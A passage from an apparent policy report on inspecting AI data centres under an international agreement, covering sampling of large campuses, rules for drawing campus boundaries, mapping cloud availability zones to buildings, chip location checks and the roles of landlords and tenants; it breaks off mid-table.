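One very large campus can dominate an estimate. Suppose 59 campuses have 10,000 chips each and one has 200,000, for a total of 790,000. Inspectors visit 12 of the 60 at random, count the chips and multiply by five. If the sample includes the largest campus, they estimate 1.55 million chips; otherwise, they estimate 600,000. The estimates average out to the correct total over many samples, but no single estimate is close to it.

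To avoid this, inspectors can always include the giant and draw the other 11 campuses from the remaining 59. They scale up only the results from the smaller campuses, then add the giant's 200,000 chips. In this example, the estimate is exactly 790,000. In practice, the smaller campuses would differ from one another, so some error would remain.

Unequal sizes also increase the design effect. If inspectors enter every building on five sampled campuses with 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8 buildings, the average is 4 per campus. But the large campuses contain more pairs of similar buildings, so Kalton and colleagues set m to a weighted average, the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This gives 104/20 = 5.2, and with ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 2.26 instead of 1.9.

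Sampling may fail to detect a violator who needs only one giant campus. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a similar problem in nuclear safeguards. The agency's sampling plans assume that all items in a group contain the same mass of nuclear material, but the mass can vary, so the paper models an operator who obtains a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. An AI developer could likewise run its forbidden training on one giant campus, so that d is 1. If inspectors drew 12 of 60 campuses with equal chances, they would miss that campus 80% of the time.

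### Which sites to include with certainty

Inspectors should visit every campus that could hold the smallest violation they consider serious, if there are few enough to visit. If there are too many, they can set a cutoff by selecting sites with probability proportional to size, so that a site with twice the capacity has twice the chance of being chosen. For a sample of 20 from Epoch AI's list, a site's chance would be 20 times its share of the total power, which reaches 100% at 785 MW. Colossus 2, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and Stargate Abilene (824 MW) are above that level, so inspectors would visit all three and draw 17 of the other 96.

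Sites near the cutoff could be misclassified. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Meta Prometheus, at 676 MW, might actually be above the cutoff. Declared chip counts could be more exact, but a state could under-declare a site to keep it below the cutoff. Inspectors would therefore have reason to use whichever figure is larger.

The list of giants also changes quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed New Carlisle first, but Colossus 2 had overtaken it by the end of the month. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record grows by about a third in 90 days, the longest interval between updates in the register Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors should therefore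 recalculate the cutoff before each draw.

Inspectors can miss a violation even at a campus that is always in the sample. If a giant campus has eight buildings, only one of which contains a violation, and the team enters two at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. Inspectors could also keep the timing of these visits unpredictable by using the short-notice inspections at random times that Baker recommends.

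Inspectors might stay permanently at the largest sites. Scher and colleagues compare the continuous monitoring in their draft with American meat production, where companies cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Keeping inspectors at every site would be expensive, but keeping them at a few very large sites would be more practical.

Alternatively, inspectors could split a giant campus and list its buildings separately. The United Nations handbook describes a similar practice in which survey teams divide unexpectedly large areas to reduce the work of listing households. Splitting makes sense if a team cannot cover the whole site and inspectors can watch each building's entrances separately. But the buildings may still be very large. If Colossus 2's 1,246 MW were spread evenly over three buildings, each would have about 415 MW, more than twice the average for a whole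 site on Epoch AI's list.

If staff can easily move chips between buildings, inspectors should keep the campus as the first-stage unit, watch its outer entrances and sample buildings within it. The number of buildings sampled should depend on the size of the campus. At Abilene, entering all eight buildings would take 20 team-days at the example's rates, compared with 10 for entering three, and the time saved would be enough to visit another campus.

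## Where a campus begins and ends

A state that declares 60 campuses has decided which buildings belong together, and that decision affects how often inspectors visit them. For example, the 824 MW Stargate campus in Abilene would certainly be in a sample of 20 sites drawn from Epoch AI's list in proportion to power. If its owner declared it as two campuses of 412 MW, each would have about a 55% chance of selection, and inspectors would visit neither in roughly one sample out of five.

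If every line on the list had the same chance of being selected, the incentive would be reversed, and an owner with eight buildings would prefer to declare them as one line. A boundary rule therefore has to prevent both splitting and merging.

Drafters can choose among five main criteria for defining a campus: a fence or property line, a maximum distance, common control, a shared power connection and a shared network. Most existing rules combine two or three of these, and none was written for sampling AI data centers.

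### Fences and property lines

If a fence marks the edge of a campus, inspectors can see the boundary when they arrive, and if they watch the gates, they can notice anyone carrying chips out. But a company can put up a fence in a few days, so it could divide one campus into two without moving a server. A fence may also enclose too much, such as an industrial park with a dozen unrelated companies, or too little, if the same company has another hall across the road.

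Property lines are harder to change, but they are often invisible on the ground. When Epoch AI measured the land area of three large campuses, it traced the edge of the cleared land in satellite images instead of using property lines. It then added substations next to the site, even if they were on someone else's property, but left out infrastructure further away, such as a power plant that supplies an adjacent substation. At Abilene this gave 3.5 square kilometres, which agrees with a published figure of 875 acres. The eight buildings for computing equipment take up a tenth of that area.

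US air-pollution rules can group equipment across property lines. They already apply to data centers, which normally need air permits for their backup generators. Under the federal regulation on new sources of pollution, equipment counts as a single source if it belongs to the same industrial category, stands on "contiguous or adjacent" properties, and is under common control. In guidance from 2019, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted "adjacent" as physically near and allowed for a narrow gap such as a right of way, so a road through the middle of a campus would not normally divide it. The EPA set no general distance, so officials have to judge harder cases one at a time.

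### Letting the host draw the line

Another approach is to let whoever makes the declaration decide where a campus begins and ends. The European Union requires operators to report the energy performance of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. It defines a data center as a structure or group of structures used to house, connect and operate computer systems and related equipment. Abilene's eight buildings could count as one data center or eight under this definition. The choice hardly affects energy statistics for large sites, since the totals are the same either way, but it would let the operator decide whether Abilene appears in a sampling frame as one entry or eight.

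The IAEA gives the host state less discretion. It defines a facility mainly by its function. Reactors, enrichment plants and separate storage installations are facilities, and so is any other place that customarily uses more than a set amount of nuclear material. A site is an area that the state marks out around a facility. The Additional Protocol requires the state to include installations at the same location that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. The state must also supply a map of the site and describe the use of every building on it.

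This boundary affects how much notice inspectors must give. Under the Additional Protocol, they can give two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting, but normally have to give 24 hours for a building outside it. A state with something to hide would therefore want to draw the boundary tightly. The requirement to include essential services makes that harder, and a similar rule for AI could cover cooling plants, substations and stores of spare parts.

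The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has a procedure for disagreements about a site's boundary. Each declared facility has a declared external boundary, or perimeter. In a challenge inspection, the state requesting the visit specifies its own perimeter, using coordinates or a description on a map. The inspected state can propose an alternative, and it negotiates the final perimeter with the inspection team. The alternative must contain the whole requested area, so the inspected state can enlarge the area but cannot cut a building out of it.

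### How far apart buildings can be

Distance is hard to manipulate once the buildings exist. Epoch AI uses it in its public database, which defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, run AI hardware, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb for distance is less than 10 km, with no hard limit. The buildings do not have to be networked together, and Epoch AI does not distinguish between a campus and a single building.

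In September 2026 Epoch AI counted 86 sites under this definition, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its more recent estimate is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and may miss many below 100 MW. Inspectors could use it to check declarations, but it would not be a complete sampling frame.

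A 10 km limit is reasonable for a database. Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana is about 8 km long, so a limit of 5 km from end to end would cut it in two. But 10 km is a long way for an inspection, because one team could not watch the exits of two buildings 9 km apart, and staff could drive chips from one to the other in a few minutes. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe has a distance rule of 15 km, but tanks and artillery are much harder to move unnoticed than a few trays of chips.

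Any distance rule must also specify where to measure from. Two large buildings may be 900 metres apart from wall to wall but 1,200 metres from centre to centre. For oil and gas sites, the EPA set a limit of a quarter of a mile in 2016, measured from the centre of the equipment on each site. The limit applies only when the sites share equipment.

There is also a problem with three or more buildings. Suppose the limit is 10 km and buildings A, B and C stand along a highway, 8 km apart:

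```
A ------ 8 km ------ B ------ 8 km ------ C
```

Building B is close enough to both A and C to share a campus with either, but A and C are too far apart, at 16 km. If the rule compares buildings only in pairs, B belongs with both neighbours and could appear twice in the sampling frame. The rule could instead link buildings in a chain, which puts all three in one unit. Every building then belongs to exactly one unit, but a unit can become very long. Ten buildings in a line, spaced 8 km apart, would form a campus 72 km long. Chains therefore need a maximum total length and a rule for where to cut them, such as at the widest gap.

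A company planning a new campus could still avoid a 10 km limit by placing buildings 10.1 km apart. This would require extra land, cables and time, and the buildings would be listed anyway, as two units instead of one. Avoiding a 1 km limit this way would be much cheaper, so a short limit needs to be combined with another criterion.

### Who controls the buildings

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a site more by control than by distance. A "plant site" is the local integration of one or more plants under one operational control, with common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities, a central laboratory and warehouses. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building within the site. It contains one or more units, the sets of equipment that make or process a chemical.

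This is the closest precedent for AI inspections, because the treaty's inspectorate selects some of the plant sites it visits partly at random. It selects whole sites, though inspectors then concentrate on particular plants within them. An AI agreement could use the same three levels, with the campus as the plant site, the building as the plant and the rack as the unit.

The word "local" in the definition prevents a company from combining factories in different cities, but the treaty sets no maximum distance between factories and does not use a fence to define the boundary. "One operational control" is also unclear for a data center, because it could refer to control by the facility operator or by the hardware owner.

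Epoch AI accepts either company, and this can link buildings that have little in common. Suppose three buildings stand side by side:

| Building | Facility operator | Hardware owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Birch |
| 2 | Alder | Elm |
| 3 | Fir | Elm |

Buildings 1 and 2 share an operator, and buildings 2 and 3 share a hardware owner. If shared companies can link buildings in a chain, all three form one site, even though buildings 1 and 3 have no company in common. Inspectors could avoid this by using only one role, either operator or hardware owner, to set the boundary. The facility operator is the better choice because it usually controls the gates and can tell inspectors who has entered.

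Outsiders often know less about a site's operator than about its chip owner or users. The main table in Epoch AI's database gives the chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and the users for 71. It has no column for the facility operator, so inspectors would need declarations to apply a test of operational control.

Control is also the easiest criterion to change on paper. An owner could transfer half of a campus to a subsidiary, or to a friendly company that leaves the same staff in charge. "Persons under common control" in the US air rules covers subsidiaries, but companies with close commercial ties are harder to classify. In 2018 the EPA considered a gas-processing plant beside the Pennsylvania landfill that supplied it. The agency took control to mean the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution requirements, and concluded that the two businesses' dependence on each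 other did not by itself require counting them as one source. An AI agreement could similarly define control as the power to order staff to move chips or admit inspectors.

If a campus were defined without a test of common control, some districts would become a single unit. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) reports that Google has a campus across the street from Meta's. A rule based only on distance would probably combine all four companies' sites. Requiring common control would separate them and simplify access, but inspectors at one company's gate could not see whether chips were leaving through a neighbour's.

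### A shared power connection

Large data centers need so much electricity that the grid company usually knows exactly where they connect. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, uses this in two ways.

NERC's guideline on large electricity users covers a single facility, or several facilities "at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection", if they could endanger the grid's reliability. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports this definition and notes that data centers are among the examples. A campus with three grid connections can therefore count as one large load. But the phrase "single site" doesn't specify how close together the facilities must be, or whether they must share an owner or a fence.

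NERC's draft registration criteria draw the boundary at the grid connection. According to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, they would apply to companies that host at least 1 MW of computing equipment as part of a load of 20 MW or more, connected at a single point at 60 kilovolts or above. A campus with three connections could therefore have three qualifying loads. NERC published the draft for comment on 1 April 2026, and according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), it is still revising its rules.

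The grid connection is a good check on a declaration, because the grid company keeps its own records and an operator cannot easily hide hundreds of megawatts from it. It works less well as a boundary, because two unrelated factories can share a substation and one campus may have several. An operator could split its campus by paying for a second connection, which may be worth having anyway as a backup. The operator could also power some buildings with on-site gas turbines, and the draft test would not cover a building with no grid connection.

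Staying below the 20 MW threshold would be much harder for a large campus. At 824 MW, Abilene would need at least 42 separate connections, even without counting power for cooling.

### A shared network

A network connection is the criterion most closely related to use, since chips in separate buildings can work on one training job only if data can travel between them. It is also the least visible, because inspectors cannot see from the road whether a buried cable joins two buildings. An operator can disconnect the cable before a visit and reconnect it afterwards.

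The US export rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), uses this criterion. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Earlier US controls covered shipments of chips but not remote access to them, because the Bureau had concluded in 2009 that selling cloud computing was outside its regulations. The new rule narrows this exemption but does not end it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

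The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at 8 bits, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which the law firm describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

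Linking prevents a company from staying below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across several data centers. Ten data centers with 700 H100s each would fall below it individually, but all 7,000 chips would count together if the data centers worked as a whole. The description sets no maximum distance, so the ten could be in ten different cities.

The threshold also depends on customers. A data center could cross it by signing a contract, with no change to its buildings or cables, and a company might stay below it by separating the computing it sells to Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider such a separation. It also considers the method of aggregation a key issue for public comments, which the Bureau will accept until 19 January 2027.

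In 2012, a US federal appeals court ruled that whether facilities are "adjacent" depends on where they are, not on how they work together. The EPA had treated a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, as adjacent because they worked together. Inspectors have a practical reason to define a campus by location too, since they must travel to the unit they sample. An export regulator has less reason to, because its concern is how much computing a customer receives.

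The choice of boundary can change which site counts as the world's largest. At the beginning of 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked individual campuses alongside groups of campuses connected by fast links. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus took the first two places, and the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, came fourth. Epoch AI, which would not combine campuses so far apart, expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1,000 MW.

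Besides grouping, the sources differed in which equipment they counted. According to datacenterrichness, SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1,000 MW in total but only about 500 MW for AI. Epoch AI counts only AI computing, and a 500 MW site would have ranked fifth on its list in early November 2026. A boundary rule therefore also has to specify which equipment counts towards a unit's size.

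### Four rules at one campus

Abilene is a useful test because its layout is well documented. It has eight computing buildings at one address. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The table applies four of the rules to the whole campus.

| Rule | Units | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's definition | 1 | The buildings are close together and have the same hardware owner |
| Plant site (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 1 site, with up to 8 plants | The buildings share utilities, and each is fairly self-contained |
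| NERC's draft registration test | 1 for each qualifying grid connection | Each building uses far more than 20 MW |
| Linked data centers (US export rule) | 1, or part of a larger unit | A network joins the buildings and could also join them to other sites |

The plant-site count assumes that one company has operational control of the whole campus. That could be the company that runs the buildings or the one that runs the chips. The count is the same either way if one company runs all eight buildings and one company runs all the chips in them.

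NERC's draft test is harder to apply from outside. Epoch AI identifies substations and gas turbines in a satellite image of the campus, but several substations can share one point of interconnection, so an inspector would need the grid company's records. Epoch AI estimates the total power of each building, including cooling, at about 147 MW. If each of the eight buildings had its own connection, the test would produce eight units.

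The export rule would not require a licence for OpenAI's use of the campus, since OpenAI is an American company, but the rule's test for grouping sites is still relevant. If Abilene shared workloads with other OpenAI sites so closely that they operated as a whole, they would all count as one unit under that test, and inspectors who selected that unit might have to visit several states.

So one address can count as one unit, eight units or a fraction of a unit, depending on the rule. The count also depends on the date. In Epoch AI's record for 24 March 2026, two buildings were operating, with a combined 206 MW. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but were not fully running, building 5 was still under construction and building 6 had no chillers. By November the campus had 824 MW, exactly four times as much, which suggests that all eight buildings were operating. A list of working buildings from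 March would have left out three-quarters of the November capacity.

Abilene is also an easy case. In New Albany, the export rule might group Google's campus with the company's other sites around Columbus but not with Meta's campus across the street.

### The clauses of a boundary rule

For inspections, the most useful boundary is one that staff cannot carry chips across without inspectors noticing. Boundaries based on distance and control of the gates come closest to this. Power and network connections are more useful as evidence that a declaration is wrong. A rule on this basis would need the following clauses, with distances that are only illustrative.

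1. **Buildings underneath.** The state lists every building that contains more than a set number of AI chips, with its coordinates, operator and computing capacity. A building always belongs to one campus, even if several companies share it. Inspectors can then regroup the buildings if the declared campuses look wrong.

2. **The grouping test.** Two buildings belong to the same campus if their outer walls are no more than 1 km apart and either the same company operates both or they share a guarded gate or loading area. The gate covers the case where an owner transfers one building to another company but changes nothing else. Roads, internal fences and property lines do not divide a campus.

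3. **Chains.** If A belongs with B, and B with C, all three are one campus. If a campus would be more than 10 km long, inspectors divide it at the widest gap, and repeat this until every part is short enough. Hyperion would remain whole at 8 km, provided no gap between its neighbouring buildings was wider than 1 km.

4. **Related companies.** A parent company and its subsidiaries count as one operator. So do companies that have agreed to let one of them decide who may enter the buildings or move the chips.

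5. **Support buildings.** Cooling plants, substations, warehouses, offices and supposedly empty halls on the campus are part of it, and inspectors may enter them. This follows the IAEA's inclusion of essential services and the plant site's common infrastructure. A power plant with no chips does not become a unit of its own.

6. **A fixed date.** The boundaries on a set day apply until the next draw. Buildings under construction appear on the list with their planned capacity and expected opening date, and the state reports when the first chips arrive. Selling or renaming a building after the set day does not change its unit.

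7. **Disputes.** The state proposes the boundaries and supplies a map. Inspectors compare it with satellite images, air permits and grid connections, and may propose a different boundary. If the two sides have not agreed by the day of the draw, the inspectors' version applies for that round. Otherwise, a state could keep a favourable boundary simply by prolonging the argument.

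## Turning cloud regions and availability zones into places an inspector can visit

Inspectors need a list of buildings to apply a boundary rule. A cloud company's customer records may not provide one, because the company rents out computing by region and availability zone, and a bill or usage log may name a zone without an address. What counts as a zone also differs slightly among the three largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

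### What a zone contains

AWS has 124 zones in 39 regions, according to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*. Every region has at least three zones. A zone can be one data center or several, according to TechTarget's *Understand AWS Regions vs Availability Zones*.

Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* defines a zone as a logical grouping of one or more physically separate data centers. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network. Zones in the same region are typically several kilometres apart and usually within 100 km of each other. Some Azure regions have no zones.

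A Google Cloud region normally has three or more zones in three or more data centers. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* lists four exceptions. In Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, each region's three zones are in one or two data centers, so at least two zones share a data center.

A zone can be larger than a campus or smaller than a building. An inspector who draws one of Microsoft's zones may have to visit several sites, while one who draws a Google zone in Osaka may find that it shares a building with another zone.

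Google also has AI zones, which have large numbers of AI chips and are some distance from the region's other zones. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists one in Lincoln, Nebraska, that belongs to a region in Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 85 km away. Another is in Austin and belongs to the Dallas region, almost 300 km away. A newer version of the page, Google Cloud's *AI zones*, adds a third in Europe. Inspectors who looked for AI chips at the region's main location could be in the wrong city or state.

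### The same name in two places

Two customers can rent machines in zones with the same name and get machines in different places. At Microsoft, this happens in three steps:

1. Microsoft assigns each data center to a physical zone, such as eastus-az1.
2. When a customer opens a subscription, which is an account for renting services, Azure numbers the physical zones for that subscription. The order can differ from one subscription to the next.
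3. The customer chooses a zone by its number.

Oracle, which offers its databases through Azure, gives an example of two subscriptions in the East US region. Zone 1 is eastus-az1 for subscription A and eastus-az3 for subscription B. If both customers list "zone 1" in their records, they used different data centers. Each customer can look up its own mapping, and Microsoft's *Get-AzAvailabilityZoneMapping.ps1* script compares many subscriptions at once.

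In its oldest regions, AWS does something similar for accounts created before November 2025, each of which has its own mapping of zone names to physical zones. Newer accounts all share one mapping. According to AWS's *S3 Express One Zone Availability Zones and Regions*, the shuffling spreads customers across zones, since many would otherwise choose the first one on the list.

To find the physical zone, inspectors need a second label, the AZ ID, which refers to the same place for every account. Until December 2025, customers had to give a zone's name when they rented a machine. They can now give the AZ ID instead, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025) announced. Older usage records may therefore contain only the name, in which case inspectors would have to ask which account it came from and look up the AZ ID that the name refers to in that account.

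Google's zone names may once have referred to different physical locations for different organisations too, according to an older guide, Packt's *Getting an overview of Google Cloud*. Google's current overview of its regions mentions no such difference, so inspectors should ask the company to confirm that there is none.

The diagram follows five customers' labels as far as public information allows. The two AWS mappings are invented, but AWS's rules permit them.

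```
MICROSOFT, region East US
  customer A   zone 1         ->  eastus-az1  ->  no address
  customer B   zone 1         ->  eastus-az3  ->  no address

AWS, region us-east-1, accounts older than November 2025
  customer C   us-east-1a     ->  use1-az1    ->  "Virginia"
  customer D   us-east-1a     ->  use1-az4    ->  "Virginia"

GOOGLE, region us-central1
  customer E   us-central1-a                  ->  "Council Bluffs, Iowa"
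```

AWS began publishing the geography of each zone because customers wanted to know more about where their data was. But it gives only the state for zones in the US and only the country elsewhere. It lists the location of one zone, for example, as "Canada". Google usually gives a city or county. With either company, inspectors can correctly match every label to its published location and still not know which building to visit.

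### Zones missing from the lists

Inspectors could open a customer account to compile their own list of zones, but the list might be incomplete. AWS may eventually remove a zone from the list for new accounts if the zone has little room to grow. In Northern California, newer accounts can use only two of the three zones. Inspectors would most want to see AI zones, but Google customers can hide these from their listings, according to Google Cloud's *Manage AI zone visibility*.

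The published lists have gaps as well. AWS lists US zones in Virginia, Ohio, California and Oregon, with one more planned in Maryland. It lists none in Indiana, although Amazon's New Carlisle campus there is one of the largest AI sites in the world. The campus may be outside the zone system, or it may belong to a zone that AWS lists under another state. Either way, inspectors who used the list as their sampling frame would have no entry leading them to New Carlisle.

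### What a rented machine is

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are software that behaves like a separate computer but uses part or all of a physical server. Packt's *Google Cloud Platform Infrastructure* describes this as a way for many users to share the same hardware privately.

A virtual machine can also move between servers. When Google maintains a server, it can move a running virtual machine to another server, and most customers will not notice. Some types cannot move while running, so Google stops them and restarts them elsewhere. Google Cloud tells customers that their machine will stay in the same zone, but not that it will stay on the same server. At Azure, a customer who does not choose a zone may get a machine in any of them, so the usage record may not even include a zone.

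This makes a list of virtual machines a poor sampling frame for hardware. Suppose a zone has 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each:

- Customers have rented 500 servers whole, as 500 virtual machines.
- The provider has divided 100 servers into eight virtual machines each, or 800 in total.
- The other 400 servers are idle.

The list has 1,300 virtual machines. If inspectors draw 13 of them, a server that one customer has rented whole has a 1% chance of selection. A server split into eight virtual machines has about an 8% chance, because it is on the list eight times. An idle server can't be selected, nor can one that the provider uses for its own work without creating a rental record. A violator could therefore avoid selection by keeping its servers out of the rental system.

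Large training jobs usually take whole servers, so divided servers are not usually a problem for them. Inspectors would still have to find out which servers a job used, and some might be in other regions.

### Where the chips are and who used them

Inspectors therefore need two kinds of records. An inventory lists every chip by building, rack and serial number, whether or not anyone has rented it. Usage records list which customers rented computing, how much and when. To connect the two kinds of records, the provider has to keep a log of which virtual machines ran on each physical server.

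It is easier for inspectors to start from the inventory than from a customer's bill. Once they have opened a rack, they can ask for the log of every virtual machine that ran on its servers in the past 90 days, including any that have since moved. If they start from a bill, they may end up at a server that is now running someone else's work, and they learn nothing about chips that never appeared on a bill.

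A provider could falsify its log, so inspectors would want to compare it with customers' records or with the chip logs that Shavit proposes. A false log would not change the physical count, because an inspector can establish that a building contains 5,000 chips without knowing who used them.

### The case for sampling zones

Using zones has several advantages over having inspectors create their own list. Zones already have names, and AWS describes its AZ IDs as consistent and static. They also correspond to something physical, since each has separate power and cooling. In Azure regions that have zones, Microsoft assigns every data center to a physical zone, so a full list of those zones would cover every Azure data center in the region.

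Providers also manage AI chips by zone. According to Google Cloud's *Global, regional, and zonal resources*, GPUs (the type of AI chip NVIDIA makes) and Google's TPUs are zonal resources, and users normally have to specify a zone to list virtual machines. A provider could therefore probably produce a record of AI chip rentals by zone with little new software.

Inspecting by zone might also disrupt customers less. Microsoft aims to update its services in one zone at a time, so that customers who use several zones can keep working in the others. Inspectors who needed to switch off servers could follow the same schedule.

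These are good reasons to use zones in a declaration, but inspectors still need to know where to go. Zones come without addresses, and a zone may contain both AI chips and ordinary computers. Zones in the same region can also differ. In Google's Dallas region, us-south1-b offers machines with NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, while us-south1-c offers no GPUs. Google's public list shows which types of machine are available but not how many, so a zone with a hundred AI chips could look the same as one with a hundred thousand.

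The mixture matters even more when a zone contains several sites. If a zone has four sites and only one houses AI chips, inspectors who draw the zone and then pick a site at random will visit a site without any three times out of four. They could choose the right site if they knew how many chips each one had, but then they could have sampled from a list of sites instead of zones.

An AI zone is closer to a usable unit. It is mostly for AI work, and Google restricts the creation of machines without AI chips there. If Google declared that an AI zone occupied a single campus, listing the zone would be the same as listing the campus. But Google gives only the city, and one AI zone could have several sites in that city.

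### Could the chips report their own location?

Inspectors might not need addresses from the provider if they could verify each chip's location using the chip itself. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out AI chips to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether a chip is at an authorised location.

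Delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from Tech Times. Tech Times attributed it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The figure is for the method in general and is not a test result for NVIDIA's tool.

Other estimates are in the same range or worse. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The Center for AI Safety, which supports a US bill to require location checks, gives about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km).

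The method is imprecise because it gives only a chip's maximum distance from the server that sent the signal, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies with proof of its identity within one millisecond could be anywhere within 100 km of that server.

The signal's round-trip times to two buildings 500 metres apart would differ by at most about five millionths of a second, which ordinary variation in network traffic can hide. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, roughly 900 times the area of the Abilene campus. In New Albany, one such circle could contain the chips of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Even two zones in one Azure region might be too close to distinguish.

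Satellite positioning is much more precise, at about 3 to 100 metres. But IAPS notes that it may not work inside a data center and that someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment.

Coverage is also limited. Fleet Intelligence works with the H100 generation, but Converge Digest reports that signed checks of a chip's identity are available only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Even a precise location check does not show who is using a chip.

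Remote checks are still useful for larger distances. They could show whether chips that a provider declares in Virginia are really in Oregon, and at 32 km they could distinguish an AI zone in Austin from the rest of its region in Dallas. Between visits, inspectors could use these checks to find serious errors in a declaration, but the provider would still need to specify the buildings.

### From zones to buildings

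The provider would match its cloud regions and availability zones to physical buildings in a conversion table, with one row for each building. The table below is for an invented cloud region with five buildings, where all the AI chips are H100s. The power figures come from the grid company.

| Building | Location | Zone | Declared AI chips | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Aston | az1 | 12,000 | 13 MW |
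| K2 | Aston, 300 m from K1 | az1 | 0 | 9 MW |
| K3 | Brook, 12 km from Aston | az1 | 8,000 | 20 MW |
| K4 | Carr | az2 and az3 | 3,000 | 6 MW |
| K5 | Dale, 150 km from Aston | None | 40,000 | 42 MW |

A sampling frame of zones would have three lines. One would cover two towns, and the other two would refer to the same building. The frame would also leave out K5, which has 40,000 of the 63,000 chips. If one company operates K1 and K2, a 1 km boundary rule makes them a single campus. A frame of sites then has four lines, which together include every declared chip.

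Inspectors should ask the provider for a table with one row for every building it uses, including those it rents from other companies, those with no AI chips and those outside any zone. Each row should give the building's coordinates and the number of chips of each type. The provider should identify zones by labels that mean the same for every customer, such as AZ IDs at AWS and physical zones at Microsoft. If a building contains more than one zone, its row should give separate chip counts for each.

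**Looking for missing buildings.** For a full list of its data center locations, Google Cloud refers readers to its certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. Such a certificate could help inspectors check the table for missing buildings, because the company obtained it for a different purpose. Inspectors could also check air permits for backup generators and look for large data centers in satellite images. Permits and images are less useful for a rented hall, because the permit may be in the landlord's name and a satellite image does not show whose chips are inside.

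Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply roughly 1 kilowatt per H100. At that rate, K1 and K5 use about as much power as their declared chips would need. K3 uses about 12 MW more than its declared chips require, which ordinary servers could explain, but so could 12,000 undeclared H100s. K2 has no declared AI chips but uses enough power for 9,000. Power consumption therefore gives a good estimate of the number of AI chips in buildings that contain nothing else, but only an upper limit in mixed buildings. Inspectors would have reason to look inside K2 and K3.

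Inspectors could rent a few machines in each zone without revealing who they were. If a rented machine let them read its chip's signed identity, they could later ask to see that chip in the building the table lists for that zone. This would directly test the link between zone and building, but only for chips that are available to rent.

The table, like the campus boundaries, should be fixed before the draw and stay fixed even if the provider later reorganises its zones. A zone can keep its name while the buildings behind it change. Google, for example, is adding data centers to the four regions that have fewer than three. The provider can still move chips for normal reasons after the table is fixed, but it has to record each move so that inspectors can account for any differences they find.

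Inspectors then draw their sample from the four sites and keep each building's zone in the frame as extra information. If az1 appears in a customer's log, they know the work ran in Aston or Brook, and they can check the provider's server log to find out which one.

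## Multi-site operators, landlords and tenants

A cloud provider's list of buildings will include some that belong to other companies. The landlord of such a building and the owner of the chips inside could declare its contents too, so an agreement has to specify who declares what. It could also make companies the first-stage units, so that inspectors draw a company first and then one of its buildings.

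### Five roles behind one rack

As many as five parties can have an interest in a single rack: a landowner that leases out the ground, a facility operator, a hardware owner, a cloud seller that offers computing time on the chips, and an end user that buys the time and runs a job. All but the landowner may rent something from another party, so a rule about "the tenant" could apply to any of the other four.

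Four companies fill these five roles at the Stargate campus in Abilene. Lancium owns the land, and Crusoe developed the buildings. Oracle rents the buildings to house its chips and sells the computing to OpenAI.

| Role | At Abilene | What it can usually show inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Who leases each part of the campus |
| Facility operator | Crusoe | Who entered, and how much power each hall used |
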